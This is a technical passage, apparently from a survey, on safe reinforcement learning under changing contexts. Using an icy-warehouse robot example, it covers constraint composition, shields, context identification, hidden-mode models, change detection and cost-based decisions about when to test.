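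The maximum is at most zero only if every violation function is at most zero, so the permitted actions are those that every entry permits. In *Composing Control Barrier Functions for Complex Safety Specifications*, Molnar and Ames (2023) reverse the signs and use the minimum of safety functions, and they show that the resulting safe set is the intersection of the individual safe sets. They also warn that each constraint can be satisfiable on its own even when no single action satisfies them all.

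Suppose the bay has an automatic door. Once its warning light comes on, the robot has 4 seconds to drive the 3 metres that take it clear, so a second entry requires at least 0.75 m/s under the door while the light is on. Its violation function is $0.75-v$. If the light comes on when the robot is under the door on an icy morning, both entries apply:

| Speed | Ice violation | Door violation | Maximum |
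| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 m/s | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.625 m/s | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.75 m/s | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

No speed brings the maximum down to zero, so the best remedy is to keep the robot out of this position. At 0.5 m/s it needs 6 seconds to clear the door, so it should enter only if the door controller confirms that the door will stay open that long. A robot that has just entered without this confirmation has not yet broken either limit. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* would call its state safe but not feasible.

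Two separately computed shields could miss a conflict between their limits, because each limit can be satisfied on its own. Alshiekh and colleagues instead treat the specification as a list of properties that must all hold, and compute one shield for the whole list. The computation also identifies the states from which a safe strategy exists.

The operator can rank the entries in advance in case they still conflict. The door entry should come first if a closing door could crush the robot and a skid would only dent a rack. Another method adds *slack variables*, which let the robot break a constraint but add a penalty for doing so. *SafeSpace* (Ong, van Wijk and colleagues, 2026) notes that this makes the problem solvable by giving up some of the constraints. If the penalty grows with the square of each violation and both entries have equal weight, the robot chooses 0.625 m/s and breaks both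 limits. If the penalty grows in proportion to each violation, the robot fully satisfies the entry with the larger weight.

The operator can also change the physical setup. A pressure-sensitive edge that stops the door on contact might remove the need for a minimum speed.

Operators can check for conflicts between entries before the robot starts work. The algorithm in *Compatibility checking of multiple control barrier functions for input constrained systems* (2022) needs to run only once, offline. If the entries all limit a single number, such as speed, checking every pair is enough, because when every two intervals overlap, all of them share a point. If the entries limit speed and steering together, three can conflict even when every pair is compatible.

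### Why separately safe permissions do not add up

When a limit lapses, the robot may do something it couldn't before, and two such permissions can be safe separately but unsafe together. Suppose the warehouse has two bays with slightly damp floors, and each trip is equally likely to go to either one. The robot skids on 10% of fast crossings and never on slow ones, and the operator accepts a skid on at most 5% of trips. Lifting the speed limit in either bay alone gives a skid rate of 5%, but lifting it in both gives 10%.

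*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem in general. In its example, the probability of reaching a bad state must not exceed 0.5. Two shields each meet that limit, but a merged shield that allows whatever either one allows has a worst-case probability of 1.

They also prove that for any tolerated probability strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield can both make every policy safe and leave every safe policy alone. The two bays illustrate why. Driving fast in the north bay is acceptable only if the robot would have driven slowly in the south bay, and the shield can't observe what it would have done there.

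The problem disappears when the tolerated probability is zero. A shield can then block every action that might lead to harm and allow the rest, without interfering with any safe policy. Ong and colleagues use a similar property of absolute safety in spacecraft control. A spacecraft that can stay safe indefinitely within each of several regions can also do so within their union.

For other thresholds, Heck and colleagues propose a *safe extension*: add a permission, recompute the worst-case risk of the whole shield, and keep the permission only if the risk is still within the threshold. The result depends on the order in which permissions are tried. If the operator lifts the limit in the north bay first, the procedure will not allow the same change in the south bay, so the more useful permission should be tried first.

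Heck and colleagues prove that updating the shield at every step can allow unsafe policies, even if every shield along the way is safe. For example, suppose a robot starts each trip with both limits in force and lifts one on arrival. It would lift the north limit on northern trips and the south limit on southern ones, which again gives 10%. Heck and colleagues therefore update the shield only between episodes.

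### Storing the assumptions behind each conclusion

Johan de Kleer worked out a precise way to keep conclusions while their conditions change, long before safe reinforcement learning took up the problem. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) describes programs that must compare several incompatible explanations to solve problems such as finding a fault in an electronic circuit. Earlier *truth maintenance systems* (TMSs) marked each statement as believed or not believed, so they could represent only one consistent set of beliefs at a time. De Kleer's system stores each statement with the sets of assumptions under which it holds.

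A set of assumptions is called an *environment*, and a *justification* records how one statement follows from others. The *label* of a statement lists the smallest consistent environments from which it follows. For the loading bay, take three assumptions:

- $I$: the floor is icy.
- $T$: the robot has standard tyres.
- $P$: people are unloading by hand.

Suppose the operator records that $I$ and $T$ together imply long slides, that long slides require the 0.5 m/s limit, and that $P$ requires the same limit by itself. The system then gives the limit the label $\{I,T\},\{P\}$. It doesn't store $\{I,T,P\}$, because the smaller sets already cover that case. To find out whether the limit applies, it checks whether the current assumptions contain at least one set from the label:

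| Current assumptions | Does the limit apply? |
| --- | --- |
| $I, T$ (a winter morning) | Yes, because of $\{I,T\}$ |
| $T$ (April) | No |
| $T, P$ (April, with people in the bay) | Yes, because of $\{P\}$ |
| $I$ (ice, but studded tyres) | No |

When the ice melts, the operator removes $I$ from the current assumptions but keeps the label the same. When the operator adds $I$ back in December, the limit applies again without relearning.

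The system can also record contradictions. If site rules forbid unloading by hand on ice, the operator marks $\{I,P\}$ as a *nogood*, a set of assumptions that can't hold together. The system then rules out every environment that contains both, leaving six of the original eight.

This makes it important to distinguish an assumption that is false for now from one that is impossible. If the operator responded to the April thaw by marking $I$ itself as contradictory, the system would remove $\{I,T\}$ from the label, which would then no longer link ice to the speed limit. Undoing this mistake takes a lot of work, because it can affect the label of every statement. For conclusions that may turn out to be wrong, de Kleer recommends adding an extra assumption at the start. Here that could be $R$, "the skid records are genuine", which would make the first set $\{I,T,R\}$. If the sensor proves faulty,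 the operator can mark $R$ as contradictory and leave $I$ alone.

With $n$ assumptions there are $2^n$ possible environments, or more than a million for 20 assumptions. De Kleer considered the system practical even with 1,000 assumptions, because it stores only the smallest sets and contradictions rule out most combinations early. Labels can still become very large in problems with few contradictions. The bigger limitation for a robot is that each assumption is either in the current set or not, so the basic system can't represent a 70% chance of ice.

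### Choosing an entry when the context is uncertain

Rosman, Hawasly and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Bayesian Policy Reuse*, use probabilities to choose from a library. Their entries are complete policies that an agent learned on earlier tasks. Before it meets a new task, the agent runs every policy on every known type of task and records the results. On the new task it starts with a probability $\beta(\tau)$ for each type $\tau$, runs a policy $\pi$, observes a signal $\sigma$ and updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule:

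$$\beta_{\text{new}}(\tau)\ \propto\ P(\sigma\mid\tau,\pi)\,\beta_{\text{old}}(\tau)$$

It then chooses the next policy, weighing expected performance against what it could learn.

In the simplest example, a robot golfer with poor eyesight has four clubs and has practised on holes at 110, 150, 170 and 220 yards. On a new hole, 179 yards away, it uses its longest club and can tell only that the ball went 20 to 50 yards too far. Of the practice holes, the 170-yard one fits that result best, so the robot switches to the best club for that distance, which is also the right one for the new hole.

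In a larger test, a drone searched for poachers in a simulated reserve using a library of 68 policies, one for each location. Three of the six selection rules settled on a policy in about 15 episodes, roughly a quarter of the number needed to try every policy. A fourth was faster, and the other two had not settled after 50 episodes.

The golfer can learn from a bad shot, but a delivery robot that tries its summer limit to check for ice may hit a rack. It should instead check using only actions allowed by every constraint in the library that might apply. The low-speed braking test is suitable because the robot needs about six times as far to stop on ice as on dry concrete.

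Bayesian policy reuse also selects one policy at a time, whereas a robot must obey every constraint that applies. Its single measure of success would combine cost and reward, which a constraint library must keep separate. The library should use the probabilities to decide which constraints to enforce.

A robot can also simulate a library's entries before choosing one. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) stores several fallback policies, such as different ways to brake or swerve. At run time it simulates them in parallel over a short horizon and looks for those whose predicted paths satisfy the current constraints. It then changes the robot's intended action as little as the selected fallback allows. In simulated tests that included changes in road friction, it had fewer failures than filters with a single fallback and took a few milliseconds on average to compute. A wrong friction estimate would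 still make the predictions wrong.

### Updating entries when the robot changes

An entry can become outdated when the vehicle changes, even if the ice is the same. Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, link each shield parameter to the engineering models that determine it. When an engineer changes the vehicle's mass or braking force in one of those models, the system recalculates the shield.

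They tested this on a simulated vehicle that had to reach a goal among ten round obstacles. The shield keeps the distance to each obstacle larger than the braking distance,

$$\frac{m v^2}{2F_b},$$

where $m$ is the mass, $v$ the speed towards the obstacle and $F_b$ the maximum braking force. In the simulation's units, training used a mass of 1 and a braking force of 2. At a speed of 2, the vehicle then needs a distance of 1 to stop. If the braking force falls to 0.5, it needs a distance of 4, but an outdated shield still allows for only 1.

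The researchers varied the vehicle's mass from 0.4 to 1.6 and the braking force from 0.5 to 3.5, and ran five trained controllers for 100 episodes at each setting. With the outdated shield, collisions occurred mainly when the brakes were weak or the vehicle was heavy. Updating the shield eliminated collisions at every setting without retraining the controllers. The updated shield intervened more often when the brakes were weak. Retraining or fine-tuning the controllers improved performance at higher accelerating forces but otherwise made little difference.

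The simulator supplied the correct mass and braking force, so the experiment covers changes that somebody has recorded. It doesn't show whether the system would detect gradual brake wear.

The loading-bay entry lists the tyres because it needs the same kind of link. If worn tyres reduce the friction coefficient on ice from 0.10 to 0.07, the robot has to slow from 0.5 to about 0.42 m/s to keep the same stopping distance. With better tyres and a coefficient of 0.15, it could travel at about 0.61 m/s. The operator should save the new number as version 2 and keep version 1, because the old tyres may go back on.

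### Library or single model?

A task-conditioned cost model and a library fail in different ways:

| | Library of entries | Single conditioned model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forgetting | Training can't change a written entry, but a learned ice detector can still forget | Training on one context can change the predictions for another |
| Generalisation | No guidance outside the written conditions | Estimates for contexts between those in the data |
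| Inspection | People can read and correct each entry | People can only test the predictions |
| Growth | More entries to maintain and more possible conflicts | One network, but it needs data from every kind of context |
| False matches | A mistake switches a whole limit on or off | A mistake shifts the predicted cost, which may be hard to notice |

If training damages the ice detector, the speed limit will still be in the library next December, but nothing will activate it. An operator who relies on the library to prevent forgetting therefore has to protect the detector too.

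False matches also become more common as the library grows. If each of 50 entries wrongly applies on 1% of days, independently of the others, the robot will have at least one needless constraint on about 39% of days. Checking every pair of those entries for conflicts takes 1,225 checks.

A single model works better than a library of separate ones when new constraints keep arriving. Agrawal and colleagues' picture-conditioned filter adapted to new forbidden areas, while three separately trained filters, each for one fixed area, could not enforce arbitrary new ones. Similarly, a warehouse library with no entry for spilled oil would not cover a spill.

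The library is the better choice for a small number of serious hazards. It is also better for rules that depend on a decision, such as a manager's clearance, because driving data wouldn't reveal them. The single model suits conditions that vary continuously and have plenty of data. For example, it could recommend a different speed for each friction value between 0.1 and 0.3, whereas the library's entry requires 0.5 m/s throughout that range.

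A library can also work together with a single learned critic. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) trains one safety critic that receives the constraint as text, so it can judge the same scene differently under different constraints. A library could store each constraint's text, the condition under which it applies and the evidence for it, then pass the text to such a critic whenever the condition holds. Language-model agents can use the stored text more directly, as part of their instructions.

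In such a combination, retraining the critic could change the meaning of every entry even if the library's text stays the same. To check for this, the operator can run the stored evidence of the December skids through the critic after each round of training, and restore the previous weights if it now rates any of them as safe. For the most serious hazards, the robot can enforce the written numerical limit as well as the critic's judgement, so that a fast crossing on ice has to pass both.

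## Working out which context the agent is in

A speed limit for icy floors doesn't help if the robot mistakes ice for dry concrete. This is true whether the limit is an entry in a library or part of a cost model that takes the context as an input. The robot can identify its context from a label someone provides, from what it observes during normal work, or from a deliberate test.

### Labels, observations and tests

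A label is the simplest source of information about the context. The shift manager sets the bay to "icy" in the control system, and the robot reads the setting. This takes little effort, but if the manager forgets to update the setting, it stays wrong until somebody notices, which can take a long time. A learning agent can also misuse a correct label. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys agents that, like SCARED, adapt only through the history in their input. It warns that such an agent may ignore an announced change as irrelevant, or rely on the announcement so heavily that it ignores its own experience.

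Passive observation uses what the robot already senses during normal work, such as a thermometer reading, a camera image or a long slide after braking. It doesn't interrupt the work, but one observation can fit several contexts. At 1 °C, a shiny floor may be wet or frozen. Normal work may also produce little evidence about the actions the robot avoids. *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (2025) describes this problem for learners that choose among options with changing rewards. A learner that rarely tries a poor option is slow to notice when it improves. A robot that drives slowly through the bay all winter and seldom brakes hard may still be driving slowly in April because it has little evidence that the ice is gone.

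A deliberate test, such as braking at low speed, usually gives the clearest evidence. But it takes time and wears the tyres, and it covers only the spot where the robot brakes, so a test in the middle of the bay can miss a frozen puddle by the door.

### The chance of ice after a sensor report

Suppose a floor sensor reports "dry" on 95% of dry mornings and on 5% of icy ones. If the weather forecast gives a 20% chance of ice, Bayes' rule gives the chance that remains after a "dry" report:

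$$P(\text{ice}\mid\text{“dry”})=\frac{0.05\times0.20}{0.05\times0.20+0.95\times0.80}=\frac{0.01}{0.77}\approx1.3\%$$

If the forecast gives a 40% chance of ice, the same "dry" report leaves a 3.4% chance. A robot that drives fast after every "dry" report on such mornings will fail to apply a needed constraint about one time in 30. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a skid would do.

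If the sensor's only other report is "icy", that report raises the chance of ice from 20% to 83%. On a mild April morning, when the chance beforehand is 1%, the same report raises it to only 16%, so about five in six "icy" reports on such mornings would impose a needless constraint.

The error rates can also mislead if engineers measured them only in easy conditions. A sensor tested at −10 °C and +15 °C may do much worse around freezing. If it reports "dry" on 30% of icy mornings near 0 °C, and the chance of ice was 40% before the report, there is still a 17% chance of ice after a "dry" report.

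Two independent "dry" reports reduce a 20% chance of ice to about 0.07%. But if a heater next to the thermometer distorts every reading, a second reading adds almost no information.

### Contexts that switch over time

The calculation so far covers one morning, but the floor can freeze or thaw overnight. The standard model for this is the *hidden-mode Markov decision process*. In *An Environment Model for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Yeung and Zhang proposed it for environments that return to earlier conditions. The model resembles the contextual Markov decision process described earlier, but the agent can't observe the context, here called the *mode*. The mode can also change during a run, with fixed probabilities that don't depend on the agent's actions.

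For example, a lift that serves a morning rush, an evening rush and quiet periods has to infer which of these it is in from the calls it receives.

The agent keeps a probability $\mu(m)$ for every mode $m$ and updates it after each step. Hadoux, Beynier and Weng (2014), in *Solving Hidden-Semi-Markov-Mode Markov Decision Problems*, give the update as

$$\mu'(m')=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{m} C(m,m')\,T_m(s,a,s')\,\mu(m)$$

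$T_m(s,a,s')$ is the probability, in mode $m$, of the transition the agent just observed from state $s$ to $s'$ after action $a$. $C(m,m')$ is the probability of switching from mode $m$ to mode $m'$, and $Z$ makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The agent applies Bayes' rule and then accounts for a possible switch between modes.

In the loading bay, the sensor report can take the place of the observed move. Suppose a dry floor has a 10% chance of freezing overnight and an icy one has a 20% chance of thawing. The chance of ice is 1.3% after the "dry" report and rises to 10.9% by the next morning. A second "dry" report would then lower it to 0.6%, while an "icy" report would raise it to 70%.

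After 30 "dry" mornings in a row, a robot that assumed the floor never changed would need 30 "icy" reports to return to its original estimate of a 20% chance of ice. With the switching probabilities above, the first "icy" report after those 30 mornings raises the estimate to about 69%.

Modeling the mode separately from the state also reduces the number of parameters to learn. Choi and colleagues tested this approach on a traffic-light problem with 8 states, 3 modes and 2 actions. By their formulas, the hidden-mode model has 393 parameters, while a general model that treats each pair of mode and state as a hidden state has 1,152. The hidden-mode model improved faster with more data and took less computing time, but the designer had to specify the number of modes.

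A constant chance of switching can be unrealistic. If an icy floor thaws with a probability of 20% every night, icy spells last five days on average, but the most likely length is a single day. Hadoux and colleagues raise a similar objection about lifts, where the controller may make a decision every second while a rush lasts for hours. In their *semi-Markov* version, the model draws a duration when a mode begins, and the agent estimates both the mode and the time left in it. More recent work, such as *Reinforcement Learning in Switching Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2025), still uses hidden modes with random switches. The assumption that the robot's actions don't affect the mode can also fail, for instance if the robot carries snow into the bay on its wheels.

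### False alarms and delay

A simpler method only tries to detect that the context has changed. *Change Acceleration and Detection* (2017) describes the classical version of this problem as minimising the average delay before an alarm while limiting the probability of a false alarm.

One common method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamically Varying Environments* (2020) lists among the tools for detecting context changes. It adds up evidence for a change, never lets the total fall below zero, and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. With the floor sensor, every "icy" report adds one point and every "dry" report subtracts one. If the sensor's errors are independent, the averages are:

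| Points needed for an alarm | Reports before a false alarm on a dry floor | Reports before an alarm once the floor is icy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 420 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 8,040 | 3.3 |

With one report each morning, requiring two points instead of one reduces false alarms from one every three weeks to less than one a year. But it usually lets the robot drive fast on ice for a whole day, which is a serious risk at 100 crossings a day. Hourly reports would shorten the delay to about two hours but would cause a false alarm every 17 or 18 days.

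A detector that looks good in theory may not work in practice. *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (2024) proves that the change detector in MASTER, a leading algorithm for changing environments with strong guarantees, does not trigger over runs of practical length, so MASTER performs much like an algorithm that restarts at random.

Detecting a change also doesn't identify the new context. A robot that notices it is sliding farther than usual still has to work out whether it is on ice like last winter's or on a surface it has never encountered.

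### Classifying when confident and testing when unsure

*Safe reinforcement learning in uncertain contexts* (Baumann and Schön, 2024) combines passive observation with deliberate tests. The robot is a Furuta pendulum, a motor-driven arm that must keep a pole upright. Before each experiment, a person may attach one of two weights to the pole, which changes how it moves. The robot receives a photograph of the weight but is not told how heavy it is. It uses an existing algorithm, SafeOpt, to search for better controller settings without dropping the pole.

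Their definition of a context depends on how differently the system behaves. They run the same controller in two situations and compare the recorded movements using the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). A *kernel* scores the similarity of two measurements, for example from 0 for very different to 1 for identical. If $\bar k$ is the average score over all pairs, then

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(X,X_c)=\bar k(X,X)+\bar k(X_c,X_c)-2\,\bar k(X,X_c)$$

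where $X$ is the current recording and $X_c$ is a stored recording from context $c$. Suppose measurements within each recording have an average similarity of 0.8. If the similarity between the recordings is 0.78, the result is 0.04, and they probably come from the same context. If it is 0.1, the result is 1.4.

Two situations count as different contexts only if this value would exceed a minimum gap $\eta$ given unlimited data. Without such a gap, no test could guarantee that it would detect a difference, because the difference could always be too small for the available data. For a kernel with a maximum of 1, the required gap is

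$$\eta=4\sqrt{\frac{2}{r}}\left(1+\sqrt{2\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}\right)$$

where $r$ is the number of measurements in each recording and $\delta$ is the accepted probability of error. The test recognises a stored context when the measured value is below roughly half this gap. Because $r$ is under a square root, detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many measurements.

The standard test also assumes independent measurements, but a pole's position depends strongly on its position a moment earlier. Solowjow, Baumann and colleagues (2020) addressed this in *A Kernel Two-sample Test for Dynamical Systems* by estimating how quickly the dependence fades. Following their approach, Baumann and Schön compared only every 50th measurement.

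Running this test before every experiment takes time and wears out the hardware, so the system gradually learns to recognise the contexts from photographs. Its classifier estimates the probability of each context and a margin of error. The margin allows for limited training data, the randomness of individual labels, and labels that are wrong because of errors in earlier tests. It is narrower for photographs similar to many that the system has already seen. Computing the margin requires the designer to supply a bound on how irregular the true probabilities can be.

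The algorithm then works as follows:

1. For each known context, subtract the margin of error from the estimated probability. If the result exceeds a threshold $p_{\text{safe}}$, accept that context.
2. Otherwise, run a controller that is safe in every context and compare the recording with those in storage.
3. If a stored context matches, use it. If none does, treat the context as new.

With a threshold of 0.8, an estimate of 0.93 with a margin of 0.10 is good enough, because the probability is at least 0.83. An estimate of 0.97 with a margin of 0.30 leads to a test even though it is higher, because the probability could be as low as 0.67. Each test also provides a labelled photograph for training.

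### What the guarantee is worth

Under their assumptions, Baumann and Schön prove a lower bound on the probability that an experiment is safe:

$$P(\text{safe experiment})\ \ge\ p_{\text{safe}}\,(1-\delta_1)(1-\delta_2)(1-\delta_3)$$

Here $\delta_1$, $\delta_2$ and $\delta_3$ are the accepted probabilities of failure for the safe-learning algorithm, the classifier's margin and the context test, in that order. If each is 1% and the threshold is 0.8, the bound is

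$$0.8\times0.99\times0.99\times0.99\approx0.78.$$

Almost all of the loss comes from the threshold. When the system runs the test instead of relying on the classifier, the bound is $0.99\times0.99$, or about 0.98. To guarantee 95% safety while using the classifier, the designer would have to raise the threshold to about 0.98, and the system would then test much more often.

The bound is pessimistic because it counts every misidentified context as a failure, although the wrong controller may still balance the pole. It also applies to only one experiment. If failures are independent, the bound guarantees only about a 13% chance that 100 experiments will all be safe, even with a test every time.

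The observed results were much better. In a simulation that used noisy measurements of the weight's height instead of photographs, the system had no failures in 1,000 iterations, compared with 55 for SafeOpt when it ignored the contexts. By the rule of thumb used earlier for skids, no failures in 1,000 trials suggests a failure rate below about 0.3%. Testing before every experiment also prevented all failures but doubled the total experiment time, and the classifier reduced that added time. On the real pendulum, the pole never dropped, and every context test was correct. But even after 312 photographs, the classifier's confidence exceeded 70% for only one of the two weights.

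In one case, the theoretical guarantee also required far more data than the system needed in practice. Recordings of 2,500 samples met the theoretical requirement for telling the heavier weight from the lighter one and from no weight. Guaranteeing that the system could tell no weight from the lighter one would have taken about 350,000 samples. At the simulation's rate of 200 samples a second, that is 29 minutes of data instead of 12.5 seconds. In practice, 2,500 samples were enough to tell these two apart as well.

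The classifier made errors mostly between similar contexts. Baumann and Schön simulated weights at heights of 1, 2, 2.5, 2.75 and 2.875, with measurement noise of 0.1. The classifier made no errors on contexts that were far apart, even with a threshold of 0.5. It made relatively many at 2.75, where the difference from the nearest height is barely larger than the noise. Raising the threshold reduced the errors, but the system could then avoid a test less often.

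Such errors do little harm when the contexts can share one limit, as with the thicknesses of ice discussed earlier. However, contexts that give similar sensor readings may need very different limits. A thermometer gives almost the same reading for a wet floor at +0.5 °C and a frozen one at −0.5 °C, but the robot can safely cross the wet floor much faster.

### Is one policy safe in every context?

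The system needs at least one controller setting that is safe in every context, for its first experiment and for its tests. Baumann and Schön acknowledge that this assumption may seem strong, but point out that the safe setting can perform arbitrarily badly. Their example is a mobile robot that barely moves on any surface.

Such a controller also has to produce evidence that helps identify the context. A stationary robot is safe on ice but learns nothing about friction. Baumann and Schön added an oscillating signal to the pendulum's safe controller to make the contexts easier to distinguish, so the controller and signal had to be safe together. For the delivery robot, the low-speed braking test is safe and informative as long as nothing is close enough to hit if the robot slides on ice.

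In other settings, slow movement is dangerous. Under the automatic door described earlier, a robot that keeps to 0.5 m/s on ice may not get clear in time. A car that stops on a motorway to test its brakes creates a hazard. The assumption is also hardest to justify for unknown contexts. If no recording matches, the algorithm correctly reports a new context, but only after the robot has run its supposedly safe controller there. A controller that engineers checked on ice and concrete may not be safe on spilled oil.

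### Later improvements to the classifier and the test

The original classifier becomes very slow as data accumulate, because its computing time grows with the cube of the number of examples. Murali, Rojas and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally lightweight classifiers with frequentist bounds on predictions*, replace it with a weighted average of the labels of nearby examples, whose computing time grows only in proportion to the number of examples. On a set of heartbeat recordings, the original classifier took 8,619 seconds to make its predictions using 10,000 training examples. The new one took 17 seconds using 87,554 training examples and classified 96.2% of the test heartbeats correctly.

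Flagging the 10% of predictions with the greatest uncertainty caught about 40% of the errors. Roughly 500 errors in the 21,892 test heartbeats went unflagged. A robot that ran a test only when its classifier was unsure could miss some ice in the same way. The error bounds also assume independent samples and a known limit on how sharply the probabilities can change. A robot's samples may not be independent, since a cold week produces many nearly identical mornings.

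*A Kernel Conditional Two-Sample Test* (Massiani, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that compares outcomes given the same starting conditions, so it could compare stopping distances at equal speeds. A test that compares whole recordings can indicate a different floor when only the driving style has changed, which is why Baumann and Schön ran the same controller each time. The newer test can also show where two systems differ, for example only when the robot brakes from above 1 m/s. It doesn't require independent data, and the agent can repeat it as more data arrive.

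No useful test of this kind can detect every possible difference, so Massiani and colleagues restrict the differences they consider, much as Baumann and Schön require a minimum gap. Massiani and colleagues' theoretical thresholds depend on quantities that are usually unknown, so in practice they estimate the thresholds heuristically, by resampling the data.

### Forecasting the next context

All these methods identify the current context, but a robot that could predict tomorrow's ice could slow down before its first crossing. Tomashevskiy's paper on proactive constraints tests this idea on a simulated car merging onto a motorway. The system infers the current conditions from a short stretch of driving at the start of each episode, instead of reading them from the simulator as LILAC+ did. It then predicts the contexts of at least the next ten episodes.

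The system also estimates how far its forecasts may be wrong. It collects past forecast errors and draws a region around each new forecast, sized so that it would have contained, say, 90% of the true contexts in the past. Suppose the system forecasts friction of 0.5 in the loading bay tomorrow, and 90% of past errors were no larger than 0.2. The robot then has to plan for friction as low as 0.3, which increases its stopping distance at 2 m/s from 41 to 68 centimetres. In the driving system, a safety filter checks possible manoeuvres against the worst sampled contexts in this region. If no manoeuvre is safe, the car falls back on a conservative action such as braking.

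The next table compares versions of the system when the context had a 30% chance of changing between episodes:

| Version | Collision rate |
| --- | --- |
| No safety layer | 17.52% |
| Fixed constraint | 6.72% |
| Constraint based on the current context | 2.74% |
| Forecasting without calibrated uncertainty | 2.03% |
| Full system | 0.21% |

Forecasting alone removed about a quarter of the remaining collisions, and adding calibrated uncertainty removed about nine tenths of the rest, so allowing for forecast errors seems to have mattered more than the forecasts themselves. The results come from three random seeds and do not include how often the system identified or predicted the context correctly.

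The system also reduced collisions on three other road layouts, but one of those results is doubtful. The averages given for the highway layout, 11.76% without the safety layer and 0.34% with it, exactly match the averages of the merging results elsewhere in the paper, which suggests a labelling error.

Forecasting works only if contexts follow a predictable pattern, and the error region depends on which days are in the calibration data. If those were mostly ordinary days, a 90% region could be right on nine days out of ten and still miss every first frost.

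### Reacting too late and forgetting too much

For the agents in Run and Ding's survey, the central problem is deciding which parts of their history still apply. Age doesn't settle this, because records from last winter may be more useful in December than those from October. The survey lists several ways to fail, which would look like this in the loading bay:

| Failure | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Context inertia | Months of dry crossings outweigh the first slides in December, so the robot slows down late |
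| Over-forgetting | The robot discards its winter records in summer and recovers slowly when the ice returns |
| Retrieval contamination | The robot looks up trips with the same route and load, but they took place on a dry floor |
| Compression loss | A summary of the winter keeps the average crossing time and omits the two skids |
| Mode collapse | The robot treats frozen, damp and dry floors as the same context |

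Context inertia resembles the belief inertia described earlier, and a sliding window short enough to prevent it can cause over-forgetting.

Run and Ding note that an agent that uses only recent records can do well when conditions change in one direction, and one that keeps all its records can do well when conditions are stable or recurring. Neither approach is enough by itself for a floor that freezes, thaws and freezes again. The robot could instead group its records by context and use the last few crossings only to choose which group to read. After sliding five times in December, it would have enough evidence to retrieve the previous winter's records.

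## Acting when the context is uncertain or mistaken

Even after the floor sensor reported "dry", a 1.3% chance of ice remained in one example and 3.4% in another. The robot still has to choose a speed, and the right choice depends on how likely each possible mistake is and how bad it would be.

### Two errors with different costs

Applying an unnecessary constraint wastes time, but missing a necessary one can make the robot hit a rack. Suppose the robot makes eight crossings between sensor reports. Each crossing takes 15 seconds longer at 0.5 m/s than at 2 m/s, so an unnecessary speed limit wastes 2 minutes. Eight fast crossings on ice would cause several skids, and the repairs might take 100 minutes more than the time saved.

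The errors also differ in how visible they are. A skid appears in the log the same day, but a needless limit only makes deliveries a little slower and can go unnoticed for months. An operator who tracks only accidents will therefore tend to add constraints and seldom lift them.

Let $C$ be the cost of a needless constraint, $V$ the cost of a missed one, and $p$ the chance that the hazard is present. A robot that lifts the limit expects to lose $pV$, and one that keeps it expects to lose $(1-p)C$. Keeping the limit is better when

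$$pV>(1-p)C,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{C}{C+V}.$$

With $C=2$ and $V=100$, the threshold is 2/102, or about 2%. The robot should lift the limit when the chance of ice is 1.3% and keep it when the chance is 3.4%. The number of crossings doesn't change the threshold, because it multiplies both $C$ and $V$.

A robot that acts on the most probable context uses a threshold of 50%, which is right only if the two errors are equally bad. At a 40% chance of ice, it would drive fast and lose 40 minutes on average, whereas driving slowly would lose an average of 1.2 minutes.

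The estimates of time lost to each error are rough, and changing them can change the decision when the chance of ice is near the threshold. If missing a constraint loses 200 minutes instead of 100, the threshold falls to 1% and the robot should drive slowly on both mornings. If it loses 50, the threshold rises to 3.8% and the robot should drive fast on both. Applying a needless constraint can also lose more time than missing a needed one. Under the automatic door described earlier, a robot that slows down for ice that isn't there may not get clear in time. If that loses 200 minutes and a skid loses 100, the robot should slow down only when the chance of ice exceeds 67%.

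### When a test is worth its price

The robot can also find out more before it chooses. Suppose a low-speed braking test takes half a minute and always identifies the floor correctly. A robot that tests first loses 0.5 minutes in every case and then makes no mistake. The table compares the expected losses, in minutes, at chances of ice that came up earlier:

| Chance of ice | Lift the limit | Keep the limit | Test first | Best choice |
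| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.07% (two independent "dry" reports) | 0.07 | 2.00 | 0.50 | Lift |
| 1.3% ("dry" report, 20% forecast) | 1.30 | 1.97 | 0.50 | Test |
| 3.4% ("dry" report, 40% forecast) | 3.40 | 1.93 | 0.50 | Test |
| 16% ("icy" report in April) | 16.00 | 1.68 | 0.50 | Test |
| 83% ("icy" report, 20% forecast) | 83.00 | 0.34 | 0.50 | Keep |

Testing beats lifting the limit when $100p$ is more than 0.5, so when the chance of ice is above 0.5%. It beats keeping the limit when $2(1-p)$ is more than 0.5, so when the chance is below 75%. For a perfect test that costs $T$, the range is

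$$\frac{T}{V}<p<1-\frac{T}{C}.$$

An imperfect test is useful over a much narrower range. If the braking test gives the wrong answer 5% of the time on either floor, it is the best choice only when the chance of ice is between about 0.6% and 20%. At a 40% chance of ice, a "dry" result would still leave a 3.4% chance, which is above the threshold. The robot would drive slowly whatever the result, so the test would waste half a minute.

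Testing is more worthwhile when one result covers more crossings. Over a day of 100 crossings, applying the limit needlessly wastes 25 minutes, while failing to apply it when needed loses 1,250 minutes. If the floor stays the same all day, a perfect test in the morning is worthwhile at any chance of ice between 0.04% and 98%.

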